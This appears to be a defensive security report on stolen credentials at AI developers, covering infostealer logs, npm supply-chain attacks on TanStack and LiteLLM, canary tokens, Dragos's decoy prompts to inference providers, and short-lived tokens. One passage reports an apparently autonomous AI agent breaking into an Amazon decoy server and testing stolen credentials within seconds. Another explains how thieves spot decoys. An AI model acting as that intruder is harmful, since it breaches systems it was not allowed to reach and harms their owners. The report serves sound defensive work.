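Hudson Rock, which sells monitoring, calls it highly probable that the February infection let the intruder in. The dates are consistent with this, and Hudson Rock's database shows no other infection at Context.ai. Hudson Rock also argues that revoking the stolen credentials immediately would have prevented the whole attack. But its database can't include every infection, and Context.ai's statement doesn't mention an infostealer. The public evidence supports only a possible link, which is how The Hacker News (2026) describes it.

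Hudson Rock also says that it had the log for more than a month before its report. It doesn't say that it warned Context.ai.

### Checking passwords without revealing them

A service that wants to know whether a user's password has leaked shouldn't send that password to an outside company. Hunt's Pwned Passwords avoids this by working with part of a hash:

1. The service calculates a hash of the password, which is 40 characters long.
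2. It sends only the first five characters to Pwned Passwords.
3. Pwned Passwords returns the rest of every leaked hash that begins with those five characters.
4. The service looks for its own hash among them.

Five characters with 16 possible values each divide the hashes into 1,048,576 groups. The 244 million passwords that Hunt added in a single update would average about 230 per group. A query therefore reveals to Pwned Passwords which group the password's hash belongs to, but not the password or whether it matched. To avoid revealing even the group, a service can download the whole collection and search it privately.

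Most services store only a hash of each password, often in a form that can't be compared with this list, so they check the password when the user types it. Basecamp, which makes project-management software, does this at every login.

A match shows that the password has leaked, but it may have been stolen from someone else who uses the same one. KELA found "Chatgpt999" in 11 stolen OpenAI logins with ten different email addresses. A match for a long, random password is much stronger evidence that the thief has this user's login. The check can't detect stolen cookies or API keys.

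### Customers' accounts and employees' accounts

For a large AI developer, most matches will be customer accounts. KELA collected more than 3 million stolen OpenAI accounts in 2024 and 174,000 Gemini accounts. The malware was on the customers' own computers, so the numbers are little evidence of how secure OpenAI or Google is.

The developer can't clean a customer's computer, but it can end the customer's sessions, require a new password and tell the customer to look for malware. A developer with millions of accounts has to automate most of this. Hunt describes organisations that noticed a rise in account takeovers in which the attackers got every password right at the first attempt. The affected customers were in a set of logs he had just loaded. An organisation with the same data could have reset those passwords before the attackers tried them.

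Employees are far fewer, but one of their logins might give access to source code or a private model, so each match is worth investigating to find out what the account could access and what else was on the computer. Sorting matches by email address alone causes mistakes. A contractor may use another employer's address, and an employee may have a customer account under a personal one. The website the person logged in to is often a better guide, because ordinary customers don't have passwords for the company's internal tools.

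### The claim of 20 million OpenAI logins

On 6 February 2025, a seller on a criminal forum claimed to have access codes for more than 20 million OpenAI accounts. The seller posted 30 logins as a sample. If the codes had come from OpenAI's own systems, the company would have had a serious breach.

KELA compared the sample with its records of logins stolen by malware and found all 30 there. They came from 14 sources and at least five families of infostealer. The infections dated from October 2023 to July 2024, so the data was six to sixteen months old. The same seller had earlier advertised 50,000 infostealer logs. KELA concluded that most of the logins on offer had not come from a breach of OpenAI. OpenAI told SecurityWeek that it had so far seen no evidence connecting the claim to a compromise of its systems (*OpenAI Finds No Evidence of Breach*).

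The sample is good evidence that the 30 logins came from malware rather than a breach of OpenAI. If they had come from a breach, malware would also have had to steal the same logins from all 30 people. Even if malware had infected half of OpenAI's customers, the chance that 30 random customers were all infected would be about one in a billion.

The sample of 30 is weaker evidence about the other 20 million logins. If it had been random, the result would have shown with 95% confidence that at least 90% of the collection came from infostealers, but up to 2 million logins could still have come from elsewhere. Because the seller chose the sample, even this calculation doesn't apply. A hidden breach is possible but unlikely, since a seller with real breach data would have had little reason to advertise it with old malware logs.

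The 30 logins were also too few to show that the seller had 20 million, which would have been more than six times the number of OpenAI accounts KELA collected in all of 2024. SecurityWeek notes that claims on the forum often prove false or exaggerated. The post later disappeared. KELA didn't report whether any of the passwords still worked. OpenAI was better placed to investigate because it could check the accounts and look for unusual logins without using anyone's password.

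### Theft through poisoned software packages

Malware can also reach developers through the software they build with, as when a tampered release of LiteLLM stole credentials. A thief who plans to use the credentials themselves has no need to advertise them, so monitoring criminal markets may not reveal the theft.

In May 2026 an attack of this kind reached OpenAI through TanStack, a set of open-source tools distributed on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. The attack used malware from a family called Mini Shai-Hulud. Akamai attributes the break-in at TanStack to a misconfigured automated workflow.

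OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the malware affected two employees' devices. The attacker accessed some of the internal source code repositories those employees could open and took what OpenAI calls "limited credential material" from the repositories. OpenAI found no evidence that the attacker had reached customer data or production systems, or had used the stolen credentials. It isolated the affected systems, ended user sessions and replaced every credential in the affected repositories.

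Those repositories also contained signing certificates, which computers use to check that an app comes from OpenAI. A thief with a certificate could try to pass off malware as ChatGPT. OpenAI replaced the certificates but did not revoke the old macOS one immediately, because Macs might then have blocked new installations of its apps. It arranged for Apple to stop approving new apps signed with the old certificate, and gave users until 12 June to update.

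OpenAI was already introducing settings that would have stopped the malicious download, but the two devices didn't have them yet. Admitting this makes OpenAI's account more credible, but outsiders still have only the company's own statement that the attacker took no code.

The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations* (2026) reported in September that a new version of the malware searches 469 places, up from 189. The figure comes from GitGuardian (2026), which analysed the version in August. The total combines separate lists for Linux, Windows and macOS, so the malware does not search all 469 places on any one computer. The Linux list grew the most, from 89 to 290, and now includes settings files for several AI agents.

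The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) advises organisations to treat credentials on affected systems as potentially compromised. A developer can follow this advice without finding its keys for sale, because its own records show which computers installed an affected package. A diary entry published by SANS, a security-training organisation, recommends isolating and cleaning the computer before revoking a token, because revocation can trigger further action by the worm's August version.

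### What monitoring misses

A thief who keeps a login, or sells it to one trusted buyer, leaves nothing for a monitoring company to find. The most valuable credentials may be the least likely to appear in public, since a login to an AI developer's private models could be worth far more than the usual $10. An empty search result is therefore weak evidence that no credentials were stolen.

Logs also arrive late. Sellers give some away to advertise their subscriptions, so paying customers may have seen the free logs first. Ruellan found that campaigns disguised as ordinary software made more than 60% of their infections in the first ten days. A company that checks a free collection every few months will learn of many stolen credentials long after a buyer could have used them.

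Old data often reappears in new collections. heise's *Have I Been Pwned* describes criminals merging recent logs with earlier leaks, and one such collection of billions of entries contained only 183 million different logins. Hunt's service already had 69% of the email addresses in his 23 billion rows, but more than half of the passwords were new to it, so a company can't dismiss a collection just because much of it is familiar. Hunt also warns that criminals may invent entries, and that a person may never have visited a website listed beside their address.

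### Whether to buy stolen data

A marketplace may show that a log contains a login to a company's internal system but hide the rest until someone pays. The company could buy the log for about $10 and learn which computer the malware infected and which keys it stole. The company might discover a theft this way, and a security firm could use the information to warn other victims.

But buying logs gives money to criminals and may fund more infections. If all 180,000 logs in Rapid7's count had sold for $10 each, the sellers would have received $1.8 million in six months. A monitoring company that buys in bulk could become one of their larger customers. The seller can also keep a copy of a log and sell it again, so the developer has to revoke the stolen credentials whether or not it buys the log. If it can identify the employee from the listing, it can end that person's sessions and replace their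 keys without buying the log.

According to the US Department of Justice's *Legal Considerations when Gathering Online Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2020), a security researcher who enters a criminal forum lawfully faces practically no risk of federal prosecution for reading and saving posts. Asking questions there may attract an investigation. Supplying information or tools that help someone commit a crime may itself be a crime, even if the researcher only wanted to gain the members' trust.

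Prosecutors have not typically charged companies for trying to buy back their own data. The guidance is more cautious about data that belongs to others, and advises a buyer who receives it unexpectedly to set it aside, stop reading it and promptly contact the police or the owner. This advice is hard to apply to infostealer logs. Almost every log contains the victim's private accounts and logins to other companies, so a buyer who knows this can hardly claim to have received them unexpectedly. Many of the relevant laws require an intent to defraud, which a genuine defender lacks, but knowingly buying someone else's trade secrets is riskier.

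US law also prohibits payments to people and groups under sanctions. A company can face a civil penalty even if it didn't know who the seller was, and on an anonymous market it may have no way to find out. The department recommends written rules for staff, legal advice, careful records and contact with the authorities before starting.

The guidance isn't legally binding and covers only US federal criminal law. A company elsewhere needs advice on its own country's rules, and an American company also has to consider state law and civil claims. Buying a feed from a monitoring company leaves the ethical question open, because the company may have paid criminals for the logs. A developer should ask how the vendor obtains its data before signing a contract.

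## Detecting theft through decoys and unusual use

Scans of public code and criminal markets will not find a key that a thief copies from a laptop and shares with nobody. The developer's remaining chance to detect the theft is when the thief tries to use what they took. The developer can plant decoy credentials that only an intruder would try, and search its usage records for signs that someone other than the authorized user is using a real one.

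### How a decoy credential works

A decoy credential, or canary token, looks like a real key but opens nothing of value. To make one from an Amazon cloud key, a developer takes three steps:

1. It creates an empty Amazon account and issues a key that has no useful permissions there.
2. It puts the key in exactly one place, such as a settings file in one private repository, and records which place.
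3. It sets up the account's activity log to send an alert whenever anyone tries the key.

A decoy Amazon key has to be one that Amazon really issued. If the developer made up a string, Amazon would reject it and the developer would never learn of the attempt. An AI developer can make decoys for its own models more easily, because its servers receive every request. According to AppSec Labs' *Canary Credentials*, planting decoys in a build system costs nothing and takes half an hour, though somebody then has to be available to answer the alerts.

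Automated attackers often try whatever they find. Tracebit, which sells decoys, tested this with ARTEX, the tool that criminals used against AI gateways in October. In Tracebit's *ARTEX keeps changing. It still hits canaries*, the tool touched a decoy in all 59 runs in Amazon's cloud, usually within five minutes. This suggests that the share of runs that would avoid every decoy is probably below 5%, but only in environments like Tracebit's.

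Amazon saw an intruder act similarly fast on a server in its MadPot decoy network. Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026) reports that the intruder read a list of tools and took 348 milliseconds to choose the one that supplied fake cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in under 13 minutes. Amazon has moderate confidence that the intruder was an AI agent working on its own.

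### What an alert proves and what silence leaves open

An alert proves that a person or program has read the place where the developer put the decoy. It doesn't show who read it, when, or what else they took. If the same settings file contained six real keys, the developer should assume that the intruder has all six and replace them.

Decoys can produce false alarms. A scanner that tests every key it finds will set one off, and so will a curious employee. The developer can give its own scanners a list of the decoys' hashes so that they skip those keys. The list needs protection, because an intruder who obtains it could hash any key they find and check whether it is a decoy.

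Silence is weaker evidence than an alert. An intruder may have read the file and ignored the decoy, or may be saving it for later. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that someone has broken into a repository, and that an intruder would try the decoy there 60% of the time. If no alert arrives, the chance of a break-in falls to

(0.1 × 0.4) / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9) = 4.3%

The numbers are invented, but a quiet decoy can reduce a suspicion without removing it.

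Some thieves also wait before they attack. VPNCentral's *AI router flaws let attackers inject malicious code and steal sensitive data* summarises a study of AI routers, services that forward requests to other companies' models. The researchers found 17 free routers that intercepted and used decoy Amazon keys. They also found routers that did nothing malicious for the first 50 requests, so a shorter test would have shown nothing wrong.

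### Where to put decoys

A developer learns most from a decoy in a place that few people can read, because the alert then narrows down where the intruder has been.

| Place | Suitable decoy | What an alert suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Private repository | A cloud key in a settings file | Someone has copied the code |
| Build system | A cloud key among the settings that build jobs can read | A tampered tool is collecting credentials |
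| Staff laptop | A key or saved password, different on each machine | Malware has infected that laptop |
| Weight storage | A token beside the model files | An intruder has reached the weights |

A developer learns very little from a decoy key in a public repository, because an alert from it confirms only that people search public code, which the developer already knows. In *LLMjacking in the Wild*, researchers at Entro, which sells protection for machine accounts, leaked Amazon keys on purpose. Strangers first probed the keys after 17 minutes on average, and after nine minutes in the fastest case.

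Build systems are a good place for decoys because one compromised tool can read the credentials of every job that runs it. AppSec Labs cites a campaign in which attackers compromised three security and AI tools, Trivy, KICS and LiteLLM. The malicious code ran unnoticed at hundreds of organisations, and AppSec Labs argues that decoys would have caught it. That depends on the thieves trying the decoys, and a thief who wanted only GitHub tokens might have ignored a decoy Amazon key. To address this, a developer can plant a decoy for each kind of credential its build system normally uses.

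Each laptop needs its own decoy key. If the company uses the same decoy on 500 laptops, the security team has to examine all of them after an alert. With separate keys, the team knows immediately which laptop to isolate, even if the thief never offers the infostealer log for sale.

Decoys near model weights should be as hard to reach as the weights. Otherwise an intruder can set off the alert without getting close to the model. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes putting the decoy in the model file itself. Some older file formats can run a small program when somebody loads the model, and that program can contact the developer's server. The alert comes only after the thief has copied the file, and it never comes if the thief loads the model on a computer without an internet connection. Formats that store only numbers can't carry such a program,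 and many developers prefer them because an attacker could put harmful code in a file that is able to run it.

### How thieves recognise decoys

A careful thief looks for signs that a key is a decoy. The public half of an Amazon key encodes its account number, so a thief who knows which accounts a decoy supplier uses can avoid that supplier's keys without trying them. A developer can make this harder by creating decoys in its own accounts. Placement also matters, because a key with unlimited access looks suspicious in a file called "passwords".

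ai.rud.is (2026) describes a thief whose script first requests a made-up web address. A real server would reply that the page doesn't exist, so one that hands over a credential is presumably a trap. Despite this check, the script stole decoy Amazon keys in several attacks in August and September 2026. In the first, it tried the keys within ten seconds on Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. On 3 September the attempt came from a machine that had never contacted the decoy servers, so it could be linked to the theft by the unique key but not by network address.

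Entro used working keys with limited permissions instead of decoys to make the trap more convincing. Working keys also let researchers see what thieves do next, but the researchers have to be sure that the permissions really are limited.

### Dragos's two million prompts

Decoys can also reveal thefts at other companies. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a study in which Dragos, an industrial-security company, sent AI services nearly two million prompts containing decoys between July and November 2026. HD Moore, the company's chief research officer, led the work. The decoys included Amazon keys for an empty account, passwords for remote logins, unique web addresses and references to private code repositories, according to *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts* (Faisal, 2026).

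The team found evidence of compromise at at least three companies that host AI models. In the worst case, thieves took about 200 Amazon keys. Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap* dates the theft to the second half of October. Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof* reports that the thieves tested some keys within hours and then made tens of thousands of requests to Amazon. According to UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains*, they looked for stored files and more secrets, tried to switch on AI models in Bedrock, and added their own users to the account to keep their access.

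Two hundred keys out of two million prompts is 0.01%, but this doesn't measure how much the thieves took. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) explains that in one case the thieves copied every request that Dragos sent to the provider during a few short windows. Real customers used the same provider, so the thieves almost certainly copied their prompts too. None of the three providers knew of the breach until Dragos told them.

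Dragos has not named the providers, so outsiders can't check most of the findings. But OpenRouter, a large AI router, removed three providers in response to the report. It also removed 125 endpoints (a provider's access points for particular models) from its "Zero Data Retention" list, which covers endpoints that promise not to store prompts after answering them. It is now adapting Dragos's method for its own regular tests. Techno-Science's *Secrets entrusted to AI exploited by strangers* points out that the study doesn't show that every AI provider leaks prompts.

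### Working out which company leaked a prompt

Dragos sent each secret only once, to a single provider, so a later login with that secret shows that it leaked somewhere on the route to that provider. If Dragos had sent the same key to providers A, B and C, a login with it would not have shown which of the three routes leaked.

That route may involve several companies. A router may pass the request to a reseller, which passes it to a hosting company, and each can read the whole prompt. Dragos can use a key to identify the leaked request but not the company that leaked it. The problem is common, since Dragos mapped about 2,000 routes and found a system it couldn't identify in hundreds of them.

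The team narrowed the possibilities by changing one part of a route at a time. It sent requests for the same model through different resellers, identical except that each contained a different secret. If thieves use only the secrets sent through one reseller, that reseller is the likely source. If they use secrets sent through every reseller, the leak more likely came from the hosting company that all the routes share. Moore concluded from such comparisons that some resellers had logged customers' prompts and that people had then tried the credentials in those prompts. The marketplace let these resellers switch on logging, so they didn't have to break into anything.

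Error messages also showed that, in one of the breaches, thieves had copied some requests that the provider rejected before any model ran. Moore infers that they were copying data where requests entered the provider's systems, because a thief further along would not have seen the rejected ones.

A visit to a decoy web address is weaker evidence of theft than the use of a decoy key, because software often opens links automatically. A login with a decoy password is also much harder to explain innocently. Systems at a Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos didn't name, opened the addresses in more than half of the prompts that Dragos sent to its models, including about two thirds of those sent with a request not to store or collect data. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, later announced that its security monitoring had extracted addresses from forwarded requests and opened some of them. The company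 has switched off this mechanism where it has found it, and reports no sign that prompts reached third parties. If that is right, a visit to one of the addresses would show that MiniMax had ignored a privacy setting, but not that anyone had stolen the prompt.

An alert may come well after the theft. In one case, someone in China opened a unique link 24 days after Dragos sent it, and several other devices then opened it. An investigator who checked only the previous week's logs would have missed the original leak.

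An AI developer faces the same risk when its engineers use outside models, since a coding agent may send a whole settings file with its prompt. Dragos advises companies to plant decoys in the material their agents read and to treat any use of a decoy as a security incident.

### Signs of misuse in usage records

Decoys can't help when a thief takes only a real key, but the service that accepts the key can still detect a change in how it is used.

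| What the records show | How a thief might cause it | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| A new network or country | The thief works from elsewhere | The owner has moved its servers |
| First use of a dormant key | The thief found it in old files | A program runs once a year |
| Requests to list models or permissions | The thief is exploring what the key can do | A new program checks its settings |
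| A sudden rise in requests | The thief is reselling access | The owner has launched a product |
| Unusual downloads | The thief is copying data or weights | An engineer is setting up new servers |
| New users or keys | The thief wants to outlast revocation | A new colleague has joined |

Thieves who resell access can generate a very large number of calls. In 2024 Permiso, a cloud-security company, leaked a key on purpose. Someone tried it within minutes, and more than 75,000 calls to AI models followed in two days, or about 26 a minute. Criminals' tools have changed since then, but the experiment is still a useful guide to how resale appears in usage records.

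An extra 75,000 calls over two days would be obvious on a key whose owner normally makes 100 calls a day, but for a customer that makes 10 million a day, they would add less than 0.4%, which is well within ordinary variation. Thieves can also spread the traffic across many keys. Amazon observed criminals keeping stolen keys in a shared pool, and a pool of 500 keys would need only 75 calls a day from each to reach the same total.

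Attackers often explore what they can access before using it heavily, so detecting that exploration can give an earlier warning. GreyNoise's *Threat Actors Actively Targeting LLMs* recommends alerting on rapid requests to many different models and on trivial test questions, such as how many states the United States has. GreyNoise studied servers left open to the internet, but someone testing a stolen key might well behave the same way.

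The Cloudflare case in Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* shows how quickly attackers can finish exploring. They used a token from a compromised build system to make about 400 requests for database copies in one hour, so a report the next morning would have been far too late. The token had no limit on network addresses or request rate. Cloudflare didn't confirm that the requests succeeded.

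A security executive quoted by SC Media recommends setting a billing alert. This is easy to do, but the alert may be slow, and it won't detect someone who only reads files. For model weights, the number of bytes sent is a better signal. Suppose a developer sets an alert at 20 gigabytes for any machine that doesn't normally load a 2-terabyte model. A thief copying the model at one gigabit per second would trigger the alert in less than three minutes, with 99% of the file still to go.

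The issuer and the owner of a key can each see things that the other can't. The owner might know that it has no staff in Brazil or that it retired a program last month. The issuer can compare customers, and might notice one address trying the keys of 50 unrelated companies. Even this can be innocent, because some AI gateways send requests on behalf of many customers, each with its own key.

### Why most alerts about customer keys may be false

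Suppose an AI developer has issued one million keys and thieves are using 100 of them. A test that detects 99% of stolen keys and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others will flag 99 stolen keys and about 1,000 keys that haven't been stolen (0.1% of 999,900), so only 9% of its alerts will be genuine. This happens because stolen keys are rare, just as a scanner's precision falls when real secrets are rare.

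An analyst who spent ten minutes on each alert would need 183 hours, or more than four working weeks, to check them all. If the developer ran the test every day, alerts would arrive faster than the team could check them.

The developer could make the test stricter, or require a second sign of theft. The table below uses invented rates for both options. The stricter test detects 80% of stolen keys and flags 0.01% of keys that weren't stolen. The second sign is present for 90% of stolen keys and 1% of the others.

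| Method | Stolen keys flagged | Honest keys flagged | Share of alerts that are genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Stricter test | 80 | 100 | 44% |
| Original test plus a second sign | 89 | 10 | 90% |

The last row is correct only if the two signs are independent among honest customers, and they often aren't. A company that launches a product in a new country may send more requests from a new network on the same day. Requests to list permissions might be a better second sign, since a growing business has no particular reason to make them.

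The right response also depends on the share of false alerts. If only 9% of alerts are real thefts, the developer can reasonably email the owner of each flagged key to ask whether they recognise the activity. Automatic shut-off would be harder to justify, because it would interrupt about ten honest customers for every thief it stopped.

Monitoring a small group of important keys produces fewer false alarms. If 2,000 internal keys can reach unreleased models, the original test will wrongly flag about two of them, and an analyst can call both owners. A developer can therefore use much more sensitive alerts on these keys than on its customers' keys.

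## Why long-lived keys used by programs are a special risk

Many of an AI developer's keys belong to programs that have used the same string for months or years. These keys are commonly considered a greater worry than staff logins for six reasons: a program can't supply a second factor, nobody notices a strange login, constant automated use hides abuse, a key is easy to copy, it may never expire, and its owner may put off replacing it for fear of breaking a service. But staff logins are also weak once a thief has copied a session cookie, so each reason needs checking to see whether it applies to them too.

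### Comparing keys with human logins

A second factor protects the login but not the session that follows. The malicious LiteLLM release of October 2026 searched infected machines for API keys, saved browser passwords and cookies, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026). A thief with an engineer's session cookie doesn't need the second factor, and neither does a thief with a key. The human login still has one advantage, because a service can ask a person for the second factor again before a risky step, such as creating a new key, but can't ask a program for one.

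Many services email the user when someone logs in from a new device, so a person whose password has been stolen may notice that something is wrong. A machine account may have no mailbox, or one that nobody reads. A thief who copies a session cookie continues a session that is already open, so there may be no new login to report. The lack of a human observer is therefore a bigger difference between keys and passwords than between keys and cookies.

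Heavy automated use hides abuse, especially when thieves spread their requests over many keys. Dark Reading's *LLM Hijackers Quickly Incorporate DeepSeek API Keys* describes one relay server that had 55 DeepSeek keys. A person's account offers less cover because people can't type thousands of questions an hour. But programs are more predictable than people. If a program always queries one model from the same two servers, a request for another model from a hotel network is suspicious, whereas an engineer on a business trip might send the same request.

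Keys are also easier to leak by accident. Programmers paste them into settings files, scripts and chat messages, while hardly anyone pastes a session cookie into a document. GitGuardian analysed data from 6,943 machines infected by an earlier version of the Shai-Hulud worm and found 33,185 different secrets in 294,842 places, an average of about nine copies each. In an extreme case reported by SC Media, a single API key appeared 57,029 times across 1,871 web subdomains.

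Allam (2026) points out in *How OIDC workload identity works* that coding agents make further copies of keys, because any key in a settings file they open also ends up in the session's logs. Allam is chief technology officer of Trigger.dev, which runs automated jobs for other companies and sells an alternative to stored keys.

Allam also says that many services let owners set an expiry date for a key, but that most keys are long-lived in practice and many never expire. Session cookies usually expire, though not always soon. In the stolen logs that Okta analysed, 71% of the Anthropic login tokens had expired, compared with 6% of the Google ones. Like a key, a password can last for years, but a thief who has only the password still has to get past the second factor.

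Replacing a key can stop every program that uses it, and sometimes the owner has no record of which programs those are. Ending an engineer's session, by contrast, only makes one person log in again. Owners therefore have good reason to fear breaking something when they replace a key, but that fear doesn't explain every delay. TechRadar's *Massive supply chain attack sees terabytes of data* reports that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys stolen through LiteLLM in March 2026 and found that some still worked almost five months later. Some owners may not have known about the theft. According to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026), a large share of the stolen files contained nothing that identified the organisation they came from.

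Cookie theft weakens the arguments about second factors and unnoticed logins. The stronger arguments are that long-lived keys have no expiry date and that replacing them takes time, both of which give a thief longer to use them.

### How long a thief has

A thief can use a stolen credential until it expires or until someone detects the theft and revokes it, whichever comes first:

W = min(L, D + R)

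Here W is how long the thief can use the credential, L is the credential's remaining life when stolen, D is the time from theft to detection, and R is the time from detection to revocation. If a thief steals a one-hour token at a random moment, L is between 0 and 60 minutes, with an average of 30. For a key without an expiry date, W is D + R, which has no upper limit.

Detecting and revoking a stolen credential quickly shortens the time a thief can use it, even if it would have expired anyway. Suppose a credential with lifetime H is stolen at a random point in its lifetime, and the defender always takes time T to detect the theft and revoke the credential. If T is shorter than H, the thief can use the credential for T − T²/(2H) on average. If T is longer, the average is H/2.

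| Credential | Revoked after 10 minutes | After 1 day | After 30 days | Never revoked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token | 9 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 30 minutes |
| 90-day key | 10 minutes | 1 day | 25 days | 45 days |
| Key without expiry | 10 minutes | 1 day | 30 days | No limit |

When nobody detects a theft, the thief can use the key until it expires, so a one-hour token limits how long the thief has access. Such tokens would add almost nothing for a developer that could revoke every stolen key within ten minutes, but few developers can respond that fast.

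Half an hour of access can still be enough to steal a model. Copying a 2 TB model at ten gigabits per second takes 27 minutes, and a one-hour token stolen at a random moment has a 55% chance of remaining valid that long. At one gigabit per second, half an hour is enough to copy only 225 GB, or 11% of the model. Short-lived tokens therefore protect weights much better when the developer also caps outbound data. The server also has to check the token during the transfer, because if it checks only at the start, it may finish sending a large file after the token has expired.

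### Credentials from 2022 that still worked in 2026

Many owners seem never to respond. GitGuardian twice retested a set of credentials that it had confirmed as valid in 2022. Nearly 70% still worked in January 2025, and more than 64% in January 2026.

GitGuardian's sample includes only credentials already confirmed to work, so it leaves out any that owners revoked before GitGuardian could check them, as well as types that nobody can test automatically. The 64% is therefore the share of confirmed credentials that still worked at least three years later. The share of all secrets leaked in 2022 that still work is probably lower. GitGuardian's summary doesn't give the number of credentials or the services that issued them, and some may belong to abandoned trial accounts with little to steal.

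Roughly 9% of the credentials that worked in the January 2025 test had stopped working by the second test a year later. At that rate, half of the remaining ones would still work almost eight years from now. Owners who revoke a leaked key seem to do so early, so a developer that finds one of its old keys in public shouldn't assume that someone has already revoked it.

### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

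A key can also become more dangerous after its owner publishes it. Developers followed Google's advice to put certain Google keys in web pages, for example to display a map. At first these keys only identified the project that Google should bill. But if anyone in a company later switched on Gemini for the project, its existing keys could gain access to Gemini without warning to the people who had published them.

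Leon explains that a new key worked by default with every service enabled in its project. A stranger could copy a key from the source of a web page, use it to read files that the project's owner had uploaded to Gemini, and run up charges on the owner's account. Truffle Security searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and found 2,863 keys that worked with Gemini. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's keys had been on a public product page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed.

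The count shows how many keys could reach Gemini, but not how many of the projects had private files there. Truffle Security also searched only Common Crawl's archive, so it would have missed keys on pages not collected there.

Truffle Security reported the problem on 21 November 2025. Google replied four days later that the behaviour was intended. Google had some grounds for this view, since owners could restrict their keys and its console displayed a warning about unauthorised use. But the developer who switched on Gemini for a test might not have known that a colleague had exposed a key by putting a map on the website three years earlier.

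After Truffle Security sent examples from Google's own sites, Google reclassified the report as a bug on 2 December and asked for the full list of keys. By 12 December it had started to block the exposed keys from Gemini, which should have left the maps working. Google also published plans to block leaked keys, notify their owners, and limit new keys from AI Studio, its tool for building with Gemini, to Gemini alone. On 2 February 2026 it was still working on the underlying cause, and Leon had seen no concrete result when he published his account later that month.

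When an employee's login gains access, for example after a promotion, a manager has usually decided to grant it to that person. The Google keys gained access without anyone having to make that decision. Before switching on a new service, a developer should therefore check which existing keys will work with it. The developer should also search again for strings it dismissed as harmless in an earlier scan, and Leon advises starting with the oldest keys.

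### LiteLLM's unrevoked master key

The LiteLLM attack of October 2026 involved a key with no expiry date, a missed revocation and a token with far too much access. Early press reports gave a different cause because LiteLLM first suspected that the attacker had used a recently patched flaw. LiteLLM (2026) states that its analysis of 23 October replaces those accounts.

According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), LiteLLM published the master key to its agent tool on 27 May and marked it for revocation, but an attacker could still use it on 10 October, 136 days later.

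The GitHub token the attacker took from the tool belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organisation, although the agents needed it only to propose code changes. That evening the attacker used it to run automated jobs that collected two engineers' tokens, then deleted the records of those jobs within minutes.

The attacker waited until 21 October to publish the malicious release. LiteLLM normally required approval from a special account locked to a physical device in its office. Earlier that week, it had relaxed this rule to publish more often, allowing any two engineers to start and approve a release. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with a second engineer's.

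An outside researcher reported the malicious release 27 minutes after it appeared, but nobody had noticed the token thefts in the preceding 11 days. A token with narrower permissions would have made the attack much harder, and the office device might have stopped the release. The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) adds that LiteLLM is now revoking every token for its internal systems and suppliers.

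The token in this case was also partly a human credential and partly a machine one. GitHub had issued it to the owner, who then gave it to a program. The program could then use the owner's broad permissions without supervision.

### Alternatives to a long-lived key

Instead of storing a key, a program can prove its identity each time it runs and receive a token for that job alone. The package registry npm calls its version Trusted Publishing. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes how it works:

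1. A package's maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository and which workflow file (the instructions for an automated job) may publish the package.
2. When the job runs, GitHub gives it a signed token that identifies the repository.
3. npm checks the token and gives the job a publishing credential that expires within minutes.

The maintainer no longer has a publishing key that could leak from a settings file. Allam lists Anthropic among the companies that now let programs authenticate in a similar way, so customers can query Claude without storing an API key.

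The identity check has to be right, however. Researchers at Bloom Security found that npm recorded only the repository's name. If a maintainer renamed or deleted the repository, a stranger could register the old name and receive credentials to publish the maintainer's package. More than 1,500 packages were open to this attack, and nobody knows whether anyone used it. GitHub, which owns npm, has since released fixes, and npm now ties a new configuration to the repository's permanent identity at the first successful publication.

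A job also needs a credential to request its token, and Allam and Arderne (2026) warn in *Some things to consider when building an OIDC issuer* that this credential can outlive the job. Their platform issues a token only if the job is still running and the request comes from the job's current attempt.

Tokens tied to one machine protect programs in the same way that device-bound sessions protect browsers. The machine holds a private key, ideally in a chip that never releases it, and the service links the token to the matching public key. For each request or connection, the machine proves that it holds the private key. But malware on the original machine may be able to use the chip to produce proofs for a thief's requests, and a private key stored in an ordinary file is as easy to copy as the token.

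Narrow permissions limit the damage from a leaked credential, even if it stays valid for just as long. If LiteLLM had given its agents a token for one repository, the attacker could not have used it to take over the others. Allam notes that narrow keys take more work to set up and that some services don't offer them.

Restricting a key to a list of permitted network addresses doesn't stop malware on a permitted server from using it. The list is also less useful for jobs on rented machines, whose addresses change and may belong to other customers the next day. For keys in web pages, Google offers a weaker restriction that checks the website named in each request. Leon calls this control bypassable, because a thief's program can name any website.

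### Do short-lived tokens make leak detection unnecessary?

If every credential expired within an hour, one that a scanner found in public code the next day would be useless. Accidental leaks are therefore a strong argument for short-lived credentials. LiteLLM's master key, which staff forgot to revoke, would have expired more than four months before the attacker tried it.

Automated thieves can try a leaked key within minutes, though. When Entro leaked keys on purpose, strangers first tried them after 17 minutes on average. A one-hour token that leaks at a random moment during its lifetime has a 72% chance of still working 17 minutes later.

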